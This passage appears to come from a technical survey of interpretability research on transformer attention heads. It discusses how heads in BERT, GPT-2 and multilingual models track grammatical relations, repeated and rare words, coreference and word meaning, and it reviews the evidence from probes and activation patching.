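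In BERT, attention was significantly stronger in the plausible sentences for four of the six relations: direct objects, subjects, subjects of passive verbs and objects of prepositions. For direct objects, the difference in log-odds was 0.54, which multiplies the odds by 1.7. An attention weight of 0.50 in an implausible sentence would become 0.63 in a plausible one. For objects of prepositions, the difference was 2.26, which would raise 0.50 to 0.91. The difference was not significant for adverbs or indirect objects.

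Some of the attention shifted to words that made sense but were in the wrong grammatical position. In the sentence where the window paints, "artist" attended more strongly to "painted" than "window" did in the same position in the plausible version. The main effects remained for the same four relations after McGee and colleagues controlled for how often each word occurs, how often the two occur together and how similar their meanings are.

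The syntactic heads in the early studies therefore use meaning as well as grammar. Newspaper sentences are mostly plausible, so a head can reach 86% on them by using both. This fits the training objective, which rewards any cue that improves prediction. However, attention in the plausible and implausible sentences overlapped considerably, so implausible meaning weakens these links but generally doesn't eliminate them.

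### Why no single head parses a sentence

A head that identifies one grammatical relation almost perfectly can still be poor at parsing whole sentences. In "The dog chased a cat", a head that finds only direct objects gets one of the four links right, plus any others that its remaining attention happens to match. To parse the whole sentence, it would also have to link the determiners to their nouns and the subject to the verb.

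No single BERT head tracks all grammatical relations well. The best one that Clark and colleagues found, head 7-6, picked the right governor for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Htut and colleagues likewise found no head in BERT-large or RoBERTa whose trees were substantially more accurate across all relations than a chain linking each word to the next.

In the translation encoders that Raganato and Tiedemann studied, 16 of the 336 heads beat the chain's 35.08%, 15 of them by one point or less. The high-scoring trees they inspected mostly linked each word to the next, so many of these heads are probably next-word heads that score well because English grammar is often local. The amount of training data made some difference. The best head in the English-to-Turkish model, which had only about 206,000 sentence pairs, reached 31.81%. Among the models with more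 data, those that translated better did not produce more accurate trees.

In principle, one head could handle several relations, because its queries depend on the word. Heads may specialize because each has only one value matrix and one output matrix. If a single head linked both subjects and objects to their verbs, it would write information about the verb into both in the same form, and later layers would need another way to tell which relation was involved. Separate heads can write the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Training also doesn't reward the model for putting a full parse in one head.

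### A probe that combines the heads

If the links are spread over many heads, a fairer test of BERT's attention combines them. Clark and colleagues did this with the classifier described earlier, which is a probe: it learns from annotated text while the model itself stays fixed. For each word j, its simplest version gives every other word i a probability of being the governor:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ wₖ αᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ + uₖ αⱼᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ] )

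Here αᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k. The learned numbers wₖ and uₖ set how much the probe relies on each direction of attention in that head. With 144 heads, the probe has 288 of these learned numbers.

For example, the invented head from the first attention table gives 0.730 of the attention from "cat" to "chased", 0.099 to "dog" and 0.036 to each article. If the probe used only this head, with u = 5 and w = 0, the exponentials would be 38.5, 1.64, 1.20 and 1.20, and "chased" would get a probability of 0.905. For "The", the head spreads its attention evenly, so all four candidates would get 0.25. The probe would need a determiner head to choose between them, which is why adding heads helps.

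This probe found the right governor for 61% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. A second version lets the importance of each head depend on the words:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ Wₖ·(vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) αᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ + Uₖ·(vᵢ ⊕ vⱼ) αⱼᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ] )

where vᵢ and vⱼ are pretrained word vectors and ⊕ joins them end to end. For "the" and "cat", for example, the probe can learn to rely mainly on the determiner head. This is the version that scored 77%.

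Clark and colleagues compared this with a probe that other researchers had trained on BERT's token vectors. The probe scored 80%, and they concluded that the vectors contain little grammatical information beyond what the attention weights show. The comparison is rough because the 80% score ignores the direction of links and the probe used only one layer.

### Whether the probe learns the grammar itself

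The probe learns from correct parses, so it might acquire the grammar from them instead of finding it in BERT. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a general check. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

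selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

A high value means that the probe's capacity to memorise doesn't easily explain its success. This measure differs from the selectivity of a head's attention.

Clark and colleagues relied on the two controls described earlier. The fall to 30% with a mostly random BERT shows that the word-sensitive probe cannot parse without useful attention weights, but the probe's formula makes this almost inevitable. If random heads spread attention nearly evenly over n words, every α is about 1/n, and the score of candidate i reduces to

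(a·vᵢ + b·vⱼ) / n

where a and b are sums of the learned weights. The second term is the same for every candidate and cancels. The probe can then learn that verbs are often governors, but not which verb goes with which noun.

The other control, the small network without attention weights, is harder to beat because it can learn which words go together. It scores 58%, which still leaves a gap of 19 points. *What does Chinese BERT learn about syntactic knowledge?* reports a similar gap for Chinese, with scores of about 68% and 45%.

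The size of the gap still depends on how strong the control is. Raganato and Tiedemann cite a supervised parser that reached 88.22% on another English treebank, so a large enough network can learn most of the grammar from annotated text without BERT's attention. The most convincing score is therefore the 61% from the first probe. That probe receives no words or distances, and its 288 numbers can capture very little English grammar, so nearly all the information about particular sentences must come from the attention weights.

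That information may not affect BERT's predictions. Graichen and colleagues point out that decoding a feature from a model does not show that the model uses it. In their review, 85% of the 147 studies that used probes reported recovering grammatical information, with little difference between kinds of grammar. The models' performance, however, clearly differed between kinds, and was better on agreement than on negation, for example.

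## Grammatical heads in autoregressive models and across languages

The evidence for syntactic heads so far comes mostly from English-language encoders. Most language models now in use are autoregressive, and many handle dozens of languages. The BERT findings may not carry over to autoregressive models, because the causal mask removes half of the attention links available to BERT's heads. They may also not carry over to other languages, because the rigid word order of English makes many grammatical relations easy to guess from position.

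### One link per pair of words

The adapted most-attended-word test in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* uses the one attention weight that an autoregressive model has for each pair of words. If aᵢⱼ is that weight for words i and j, the head's guess for the governor of word i is

guess(i) = the other word j in the sentence with the largest aᵢⱼ

This table applies the rule to the invented head from the first section, with the causal mask on. Each entry is the weight that the later word of the pair gives to the earlier one.

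| Word | The | dog | chased | a | cat | Guess | True governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | 0.269 | 0.107 | 0.250 | 0.036 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.269 | – | 0.787 | 0.250 | 0.099 | chased | chased |
| a | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | – | 0.036 | three-way tie | cat |
| cat | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.730 | 0.036 | – | chased | chased |

The two articles show how the difference in scale described earlier can distort the test's results, although it had little effect on the scores of real models. Before the softmax, each noun gives its article a score of 0. But "dog" can attend to only two tokens and "cat" can attend to five, so the first article gets a weight of 0.269 and the second gets 0.036. The head gets "The" right only because "The" comes early in the text.

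Aoyama and Wilcox then took the head with the highest accuracy for each relation R and combined the results:

UAS = Σ_R (n_R × accuracy of the best head for R) / Σ_R n_R

where n_R is the number of word pairs with that relation. If the best determiner head were right for 540 of 600 determiners and the best object head for 140 of 200 objects, the score would be 680/800, or 85%. This is not the accuracy of a parser built from attention, because the treebank supplies each word's relation and so determines which head to consult.

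Aoyama and Wilcox scored three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and several GPT-2-style models of their own that had at most two layers. Pythia is a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The score rose abruptly early in training, so heads in autoregressive models come to link grammatically related words. But Aoyama and Wilcox did not compare the score with a fixed-offset baseline. Many related words are neighbours, so a new previous-token head would also raise the score, and it is unclear how much of the rise reflects grammar.

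### Dependencies in GPT-2

An earlier study shows how much position can matter. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and took the grammatical links from an automatic parser. They discarded attention to the first token, which averaged 57% of the total. For each head, they then calculated the share of the remaining attention that connected grammatically linked tokens:

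alignment = Σ αᵢⱼ dep(i, j) / Σ αᵢⱼ

where dep(i, j) is 1 if the two tokens are linked, in either direction, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the most-attended-word test, this measure counts all of a head's attention and covers all relations at once.

The highest alignment of any head in GPT-2 small was 0.42, for head 4-11 (counting layers and heads from zero). This head attends to the previous token, and its pattern hardly changed from one sentence to another. In the same text, 42% of neighbouring tokens were grammatically linked, so a rule that always picks the previous token would score the same. This does not rule out heads that specialise in one grammatical relation, because a head that found every direct object would still have a low alignment if it spread its attention over unrelated words the rest of the time.

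Vig and Belinkov conclude that attention matches dependencies best in the middle layers, with a peak in layers 2 to 4 (the third to fifth of twelve). Attention also covered the shortest distances in these layers, and alignment and average distance had a correlation of −0.73 across all heads. The chance that a dependency linked two tokens fell from 0.42 for neighbours to 0.07 at five tokens apart and 0.02 at ten. The peak may therefore show where attention is most local rather than where the model handles grammar.

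*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* found a similar depth with a different method. In GPT-2 small models trained from scratch on English, attention to words such as "the" and "of" was concentrated in a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4. But this method measures which words receive attention, not whether the link is grammatically correct.

The deepest layers had low alignment, but some of their heads clearly used sentence structure. Vig and Belinkov looked at the sentences that produced each head's largest attention weights. Head 11-10 attended from the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun, for example from "Germany" back to "prospects" in "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany". The two words have no direct grammatical link, so this attention does not count toward the alignment score. But the next word is likely to be a verb,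 and "prospects" is the best clue to which verb.

Dependency scores have a general problem when used on autoregressive models. To predict a verb, the model must find the subject while processing the word before the verb. The verb can attend to its subject only after the model has predicted the verb. That attention may still help with the words that follow, but a treebank does not mark the earlier link, from the preceding word to the subject, unless those two words happen to be related.

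### Little direct evidence from large models

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes syntactic heads as "amply shown to be present in LLMs" and translation models. Four of the five studies it cites for this are from 2018 or 2019 and examined BERT, RoBERTa or translation models.

Newer evidence of the same kind is scarce. McGee and colleagues included two autoregressive models in their tests of plausible and implausible sentences. Otherwise, a limited search for work from 2025 onwards found full dependency scoring of autoregressive models only in the study by Aoyama and Wilcox, whose largest model has 410 million parameters. Such work may exist for the largest current models, but the search found none, and BERT's accuracy figures may not apply to them. Outside researchers cannot inspect the attention weights of closed models.

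Studies of somewhat larger models usually look for grammar in the token vectors instead. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, used structural probes on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. A structural probe learns a matrix B that makes the distance between two words' vectors match the number of steps between the words in the parse tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ steps from word i to word j

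where hᵢ is the vector for word i, here taken from layer 16 of 32. The probes recovered grammatical links far more accurately than the raw vectors did, but they had the same bias towards nearby words that complicates the study of attention heads. In simple sentences, putting a few adverbs between the subject and the verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. How predictable the words were made little difference.

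Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each relation separately in models of several sizes and designs. Two factors predicted most of the differences between relations: the distance between the related words, including how much it varied, and the diversity of the governors. These studies show that larger autoregressive models carry grammatical information, but not which heads produce it, since every vector combines the output of many heads and feed-forward networks.

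### Multilingual BERT in 18 languages

The best evidence on attention and grammar beyond English still comes from a bidirectional model. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, studied multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages, so differences in content could not affect the comparison. For each pair of words, they multiplied the attention weights in the two directions, αᵢⱼ × αⱼᵢ, and extracted the maximum spanning tree from these products. In an autoregressive model, this product would always be zero. They scored the trees by UUAS, the share of links recovered regardless of direction, and compared them with a baseline that links every word to its neighbours.

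| Language | Neighbour baseline | Best head | Gain in points | Best head after training on parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40% | 53% | 13 | 78% |
| German | 36% | 49% | 13 | 76% |
| English | 36% | 47% | 11 | 71% |
| Korean | 55% | 64% | 9 | 64% |
| Arabic | 50% | 53% | 3 | 76% |
| Turkish | 52% | 55% | 3 | 55% |
| Hindi | 46% | 48% | 2 | 72% |
| French | 40% | 41% | 1 | 45% |
| Chinese | 41% | 42% | 1 | 38% |

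The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages. Ravishankar and colleagues describe Arabic, Czech, Korean and Turkish as comparatively easy to decode. They suggest that languages which express grammar through word endings need fewer small words, so related words are more often neighbours. But this closeness also raises the baseline, and in Arabic and Turkish the best head beat it by only three points, far less than in German or English, where the raw scores are lower.

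The heads for French and Italian gained only one point each, while those for Spanish and Portuguese gained 10 and 9. Ravishankar and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. For Chinese and Japanese, they point to the tokenizer, which splits much of the text into single characters, so some heads may be joining characters into words instead of linking words to each other.

The same head often produced the best trees in several languages. Head 10-8 (counting from one) was best in Czech, English, Finnish, German, Polish, Russian and Swedish. Head 2-3 was best in Chinese, French, Hindi and Japanese, but it beat the baseline by only one or two points. It is probably a positional head that scores best where no other head matches the grammar well.

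Results for single relations are more convincing. Adjectives and determiners were easy in most languages, with average scores of 85% and 88%. Subjects averaged 58% and objects 64%, with large differences between languages. Head 3-9 tracked subjects in both English and Hindi, scoring 60% and 52%. English subjects usually come shortly before the verb, and the best fixed offset finds 39% of them. In Hindi, the object usually stands between the subject and the verb, so the best offset finds only 10%. A positional rule could not match these scores, so the head must be using something the two languages share. The best head for objects varied more between languages.

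### What training on parsing changes

Heads may produce poor trees because attention cannot represent them well, or because predicting missing words does not require them. To find out which, Ravishankar and colleagues attached a parser to multilingual BERT, trained the whole system on annotated sentences, and extracted trees from the attention weights again. Averaged over the 18 languages, the best head's score rose from 49% to 66%, against a baseline of 43%. Attention can therefore represent much more of a parse tree than it does after ordinary training.

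The extracted trees came from the same treebanks used for this training, so memorisation could explain part of the gain. The improvement was also uneven. Spanish rose from 50% to 77%, while Korean and Turkish did not change, and Chinese and Japanese fell slightly.

Ravishankar and colleagues then trained only one set of the model's matrices at a time. The average score of the best head was 55% when they trained only the key matrices, 63% with only the queries and 64% with only the values. They were surprised that the values did so well, because the value matrices play no part in computing a head's own attention weights. But changing the values in one layer changes the vectors from which later layers compute their queries and keys. In 15 of the 18 languages, the best head in the value-only version was in the last layer, where changes in all eleven earlier layers could affect it.

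### Activation patching and subject-verb agreement

Dependency scores show where heads attend, but not whether the model relies on those heads to get the grammar right. Activation patching tests this by replacing a component's output with the output it produces for a different input. Ablation instead removes the output or replaces it with an average.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used it to find the heads involved in subject-verb agreement in 29 languages. They tested six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each prompt introduced a present-tense conjugation, named the verb and ended with a pronoun. For the verb "speak", the correct continuation is "speaks" after "he" and "speak" after "I".

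The method first runs the model on the "he" prompt and saves every head's output. It then runs the model on the "I" prompt, but replaces one head's output with the saved one. If the head carries information about the subject, the model should now lean towards "speaks". Gidi and colleagues measured this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let Δ be the logit of the form that fits "he" minus the logit of the form that fits "I". Then

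recovery = (Δ patched − Δ "I" prompt) / (Δ "he" prompt − Δ "I" prompt)

If Δ is 4 for the "he" prompt, −2 for the "I" prompt and −0.5 after patching, then patching the head recovers 1.5/6, or 25%, of the difference. Repeating this for each head shows which heads matter for agreement in that language.

For languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between different languages' maps within the same model was 0.59. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the forms compared. This is good evidence that the models reuse some of the same heads across languages, but the standard deviation was 0.32, and some pairs of languages had little in common. Gidi and colleagues removed the signs before comparing maps, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another counts as shared.

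A second measure, how much patching raises the logit of the correct token, made it possible to include Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs do not change with the subject. On this measure, the maps for these four languages resembled those for conjugating languages much less than the maps for conjugating languages resembled each other. English fell in between, and in all six models its maps were closer to those for conjugating languages on contrasts that involve "he speaks" than on other contrasts.

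Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. However, noise could be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. When the verb has the same form after both pronouns, switching pronouns may hardly change the verb's logit. The map would then be mostly noise and correlate poorly with any other map. The low similarity among the non-conjugating languages fits both explanations.

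Gidi and colleagues also measured where the 20 most important heads attended just before the model produced the verb ending. In conjugating languages, these heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. Most of the rest went to parts of the prompt other than the pronoun and the verb. Many of these heads might therefore not stand out as subject heads in an attention table, even though their output affects agreement.

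When a head was important in two languages, it divided its attention among the pronoun, the verb and everything else in very similar ways in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because profiles with only three categories, one of which takes most of the attention, will almost always look similar. Even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the paper treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The prompts also resemble a grammar exercise, so the results may not hold for ordinary sentences.

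### Heads that affect word order in translation

French usually puts the adjective after the noun and Dutch puts it before, so a model translating "the green car" must choose the order before producing the first word after the article. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used patching to find where this happens in Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. The main run translated "I saw the green car" into French, where the next word should be "voiture" (car). The patch came from a run that translated "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the next word is "rode" (red).

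The two runs differ in language, word order and content, so the next word shows which of the three the patch has changed. In Llama 3, patching an early layer left "voiture" (car) in place. From layer 14, the prediction became "verte" (green), which follows Dutch word order but is still French. From layer 17 it became the Dutch "groene" (green), and from layer 19 "rode" (red). The effect was smaller on average than in this example. Across all the noun-phrase prompts, patching a layer raised the probability of words like "verte" by at most 0.09 in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT.

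Within the layer where the order switched, the study patched one head at a time and compared its effect with the layer's average:

R = (probability of a word after patching this head) / (average probability of that word after patching each head in the layer)

One head stood out in Llama 3 (H14.25) and one in Aya Expanse (H15.0). These heads raised the probability of words with the patched order to as much as three to five times the average. This ratio, R, can make a small effect look large, since raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.04 gives an R of about 4. In mGPT, the two strongest heads had R values of only 1.44 and 1.27, and the stronger one also shifted the output towards the patched language. The three models differ in size and training data, so comparing them cannot explain why mGPT has no clearly specialized head.

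Because each language in the study has a fixed order for these phrases, a head that seems to control word order might instead control the choice of language. To separate the two, the study replaced the head's output with its average output for a different target language. For a translation into French, for example, the replacement could come from Vietnamese, which has the same order, or German, which has the opposite order. In Llama 3 and mGPT, replacements from languages with the opposite order changed the balance between nouns and adjectives more than those from languages with the same order, with little effect on the choice of language. The changes were small, though, and the pattern was weaker in Aya Expanse. It was also absent in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse for translations into German.

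The study found that these heads' average outputs for French, Italian and Vietnamese were no more similar to each other than to those for German or Dutch. This is evidence against one common signal for "noun first", though such a signal could still occupy a small part of the output that a comparison of whole vectors would miss. The study selected these heads by the effect of their output, not by their attention patterns, so a head that influences word order does not necessarily attend from adjectives to nouns.

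## Heads that respond to word identity, word meaning and coreference

Some heads select their target based on which words are present. They differ from heads that follow a grammatical relation such as verb and object, which can hold between almost any two words. The target may be the rarest word in the sentence, an earlier copy of the current word, or the name a pronoun refers to. The labels given to these heads often suggest that they respond to meaning, but word frequency, repetition or adjacency can produce much the same attention.

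### Rare words

Voita and colleagues examined four translation encoders and found in each a first-layer head that attended most to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. They scored this head only on sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent ones, because when all the words are very common, as in "I know what you want", it hardly matters which is the rarest. In the subtitle sentences that met this condition, the head's largest attention weight fell on the rarest token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In the models trained on news and similar text, it fell on one of the two rarest more than 50% of the time.

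The lower figure for news is more impressive because news sentences are about three times as long. A random choice would pick one of the two rarest tokens about 25% of the time in an average subtitle sentence and about 8% in an average news sentence.

It is unclear whether the head responds to rare tokens or to content words. Most rare tokens are names, nouns, verbs or fragments of unusual words, while the 500 most frequent tokens probably include nearly all the words like "the" and "of". A head that favoured content words would therefore often attend to the rarest token too, and the eligibility condition keeps the sentences where this is likely. A better test would compare two nouns of different frequency, or a rare function word such as "notwithstanding" with a common noun. Voita and colleagues made neither comparison. Frequency is still a plausible cue, since Kobayashi and colleagues found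 that it strongly affects the length of BERT's value vectors.

The rare-word head also spreads its attention unusually widely, favouring rare tokens but still attending to many others. Voita and colleagues estimated each head's contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a prediction and divides the credit for it among the parts of the network. Heads with a large contribution usually put most of their weight on one token. The rare-word head contributed far more than any other head in its layer, but its largest weight was low on average.

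### Repeated words

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of that token, whereas an induction head attends to the token after the copy. Kevin Wang and colleagues described duplicate-token heads in 2022, when they traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". These heads attend from the second "John" to the first.

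The first-layer attention score contains a term that depends only on the two words:

(WQ eᵢ) · (WK eⱼ)

If WQ and WK map a token's vector to similar directions, this term tends to be largest when tokens i and j are identical. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) calculated the term from the weights alone for pairs of tokens in the vocabulary. For one of 12 heads, a token's score was highest with itself, which showed as a clear diagonal line in the table of scores.

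Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, proposes that some heads test whether a token has occurred before, and compares them to Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records the members of a set in a fixed number of bits. It never misses a stored item, but it sometimes wrongly reports that an item is stored, and these false positives become more common as it fills up.

Balogh wrote 100 sentences in three versions. One version repeats a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another replaces the second "doctor" with "physician", and the third has no repeated content words. Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small attended strongly from the repeated word to its first occurrence, and did so for nearly every repeat.

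A second test measured false positives. Each 200-token sequence contained 5 to 180 different tokens, five probe tokens that matched no earlier token, and padding. A probe counted as a false positive if it gave more than 0.1 of its attention to earlier tokens. The table counts layers and heads from zero.

| Head | Weight on exact repeat | Synonym's weight, as share of repeat's | False positives, 5 different tokens | 20 | 180 |
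|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.478 | 8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 0-5 | 0.452 | 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 1-11 | 0.478 | 29% | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 3-0 | 0.277 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Head 3-0 gives a false positive every time, like the ordinary heads Balogh used for comparison, so it attends to earlier text whether or not anything matches. In an earlier version of the experiment, the sequences grew longer as the number of different tokens rose, and 3-0 looked like a clear example of a Bloom filter. Balogh removed it from the list after holding the length constant.

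Heads 0-1 and 0-5 do detect repeats, but they don't behave like Bloom filters, because they hardly fill up. A 64-bit filter holding 180 items would give false positives more than 94% of the time. That leaves 1-11, whose errors follow the theoretical curve for a filter with m bits, k hash functions and n stored items:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The formula fits essentially perfectly with m at about 5 and k at 0.86, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the formula has two adjustable numbers and three of the five data points are at 100%.

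The rise may also have a simpler explanation, which is that small attention weights add up. In a related analysis, Balogh summed a probe's attention over all earlier tokens. If the capacity test did the same, five unrelated tokens with weights of 0.01 each would total 0.05, below the threshold, and 20 would total 0.20. An attention head keeps a separate key for every earlier token, so it has no fixed-size store that could fill up.

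In another experiment that supports this reading, Balogh measured attention to a single earlier word from probes whose vectors varied in similarity to that word's. At a cosine similarity of 0.9 (identical directions score 1), the false-positive rate was 37% for head 0-5, 58% for 0-1 and 85% for 1-11. At 0.4, it was at most 1% for all three. Head 1-11 therefore rarely treats a dissimilar word as a repeat when there is only one earlier word to attend to, and its many errors in the capacity test probably come from having many. The three heads seem to differ in how similar two vectors must be to count as a match.

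All three heads were already known, and they rank among the four strongest duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. Balogh adds evidence that they respond to repeats in general. They gave repeated words other than names an average weight of 0.276, compared with 0.099 for other duplicate-token heads, and they also picked out repeats in 761 Wikipedia passages. Balogh reports 34 more candidates in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and Pythia 160M, but these counts seem to come from the first test, which head 3-0 also passed.

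The weights on an exact repeat are close to one half, perhaps because the current token matches itself about as well as it matches its copy. If so, a first-layer head gets almost the same information about the word from both places, and the copy mainly adds its own position. These heads also do more than detect repeats. When Balogh replaced the candidates' outputs with their averages, perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeated words and by 13.0% on sentences without them.

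### Coreference in BERT

Matching repeated words can resolve many coreferences, since a text often refers to the same person or thing by the same word. Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads on annotated documents, which they cut to 128 tokens. For each mention (an expression that refers to something already mentioned), they checked whether its main word attended most to the main word of any earlier mention of the same thing. The best head was 5-4, counting from one.

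| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Head 5-4 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |
| Rule-based system | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |

The rule-based system looks first for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. If all of these fail, it takes the nearest remaining mention. Head 5-4 comes within four points of the system's overall score without any training on coreference.

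For proper names, the head is only 6 points better than word matching, so most of its success there could come from matching repeated names. For common nouns, it is 18 points better than word matching and comes closest to the rule-based system. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms. Their examples fit this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

The head's 64% score on pronouns needs the most careful interpretation. Word matching alone gets 47% right, because one "he" often follows another and any earlier mention of the same person counts as correct. Some of the head's correct answers must come from these easy pairs, so the score does not show how often the head links a pronoun to a name, which is what people usually mean by resolving a pronoun. The test also supplies the mentions, so the head never has to identify which phrases refer back to something.

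### Pronouns in current models

An autoregressive model has to choose a pronoun before it can attend from that pronoun to earlier words. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio studied this choice in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models in *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026). After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "them" or "her". If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" becomes a poor choice. They used activation patching to move head outputs from the "bike" prompt into the "sister" prompt, and looked for heads whose patched outputs lowered the probability of "them".

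They describe three groups of heads. In the first, words in the text attend to earlier mentions of the same person, such as "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". Head 5-4 in BERT makes the same kind of link. The second group attends to the parts of "Mary and her sister" and passes on the information that they are plural. The third attends from the last token, "at", to the people the next pronoun will refer to, and directly affects which pronoun the model predicts. A coreference test that starts from pronouns in the text would miss this third group.

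Swapping "sister" for "bike" also changes whether the second noun is a person, and a head could carry that information instead of plurality. Dang and colleagues' second comparison is useful here because it keeps both nouns and replaces "and" with "with". This change also makes the models less likely to choose a plural pronoun. However, all the sentences follow templates, and the patching used only prompts for which the model already preferred "them".

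Some of the heads that help models choose pronouns may copy whole concepts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used patching to separate these heads, which copy a word as a unit, from heads that copy exact tokens. Removing a small set of the concept-copying heads greatly reduced the models' accuracy at using the right pronoun for a person, while removing the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

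Translation gives a stricter test, because the right pronoun can depend on a word in another sentence. A German translation of "I bought a lamp. It broke" needs "sie" for "it" because "Lampe" is feminine. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and two EuroLLM models give the correct translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong pronoun.

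They then forced individual heads to attend to a chosen token. To give that token a weight of C, they replaced its score with

s = ln( C / (1 − C) × Σ exp(scores of the other tokens) )

and set C to 0.99, which leaves 0.01 for all the other tokens together. In EuroLLM 1.7B, where the unmodified accuracy was 83.14%, forcing head 18-6 to attend to the antecedent (the word the pronoun stands for) in the German text raised accuracy by 3.00 points. Head 19-4 gained 2.84 points in the same way, and 2.72 points when Maka and colleagues instead trained its query and key matrices to attend there. Such heads can evidently use information from the antecedent if they attend to it.

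Forcing head 21-15 to attend to the English pronoun produced the largest gain among the four detailed examples, 3.58 points. Earlier heads may already have brought information from "lamp" to the pronoun's position.

A head that attends strongly to the antecedent does not necessarily matter for translation accuracy. Head 11-1 in the same model attends strongly from the English pronoun to its English antecedent, but increasing that weight did not improve accuracy, possibly because the head was already attending enough. Maka and colleagues tested this explanation on two other heads that attended strongly and showed no gain, and found that reducing their weights to 0.01 made no clear difference either. They suspect that other heads supply the same information. They also found that some heads improved accuracy in different translation tasks when forced to attend to several different kinds of word,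 so "coreference head" is too narrow a name for them.

### Ambiguous words

"Lamb" means an animal in "the friendly lamb" and meat in "the marinated lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads in Pythia 14M and 410M that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that determines its meaning. They measured how well each model separates meanings by comparing its vectors for the noun in two sentences. People judged how related the two uses were, and the distance between the vectors explained 15% of the variation in those judgments for the 14M model and 52% for the 410M model.

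In the 14M model, head 3-2 (counting from one) gave the deciding word an average attention weight of 0.76. But the deciding word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token could score just as high. Rivière and Trott tried three ways to rule out this explanation.

They first subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token. During training, heads 3-1 and 3-2 both attended more strongly to deciding words than to previous tokens in general, but by the end only 3-2 still did so by a significant margin. They then inserted words after the deciding word, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3-2 attended mainly to "of", while 3-1 still attended to "friendly". Head 3-2 is therefore best described as a previous-token head that attends more strongly to some words than others.

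Finally, they changed the part of speech of the deciding word, as in "He swung the bat" and "The pond was drained". In the 14M model, the heads that attended to deciding verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to deciding nouns. In the 410M model, a few heads, including 1-14 and 4-7, attended to the deciding word whatever its part of speech. Head 1-14 also kept attending to it when other words came in between.

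Even these heads may not respond to ambiguity. Rivière and Trott did not test unambiguous nouns, such as "pork" in "marinated pork", and point out that the heads might help to put any noun in context. A head that links adjectives to nouns, like those in BERT, would pass several of the same tests. The evidence that models use these heads also varies with model size. Setting a head's query and key matrices to zero makes it spread its attention evenly. In the 14M model, doing this to heads 3-1 and 3-2 impaired the separation of meanings much more than doing it to other heads in the same layer. In the 410M model, doing it to six such heads had a tiny effect on average and none in the best layer.

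Rivière and Trott also examined nine training runs of the 14M model that differed from the original only in their seed. In every run, attention to the deciding word rose most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Some head therefore reliably comes to attend to the word before the noun. However, Rivière and Trott repeated only the original measurement for these runs, not the tests with changed sentences, so many of those heads could be previous-token heads like 3-2.

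### Successor heads

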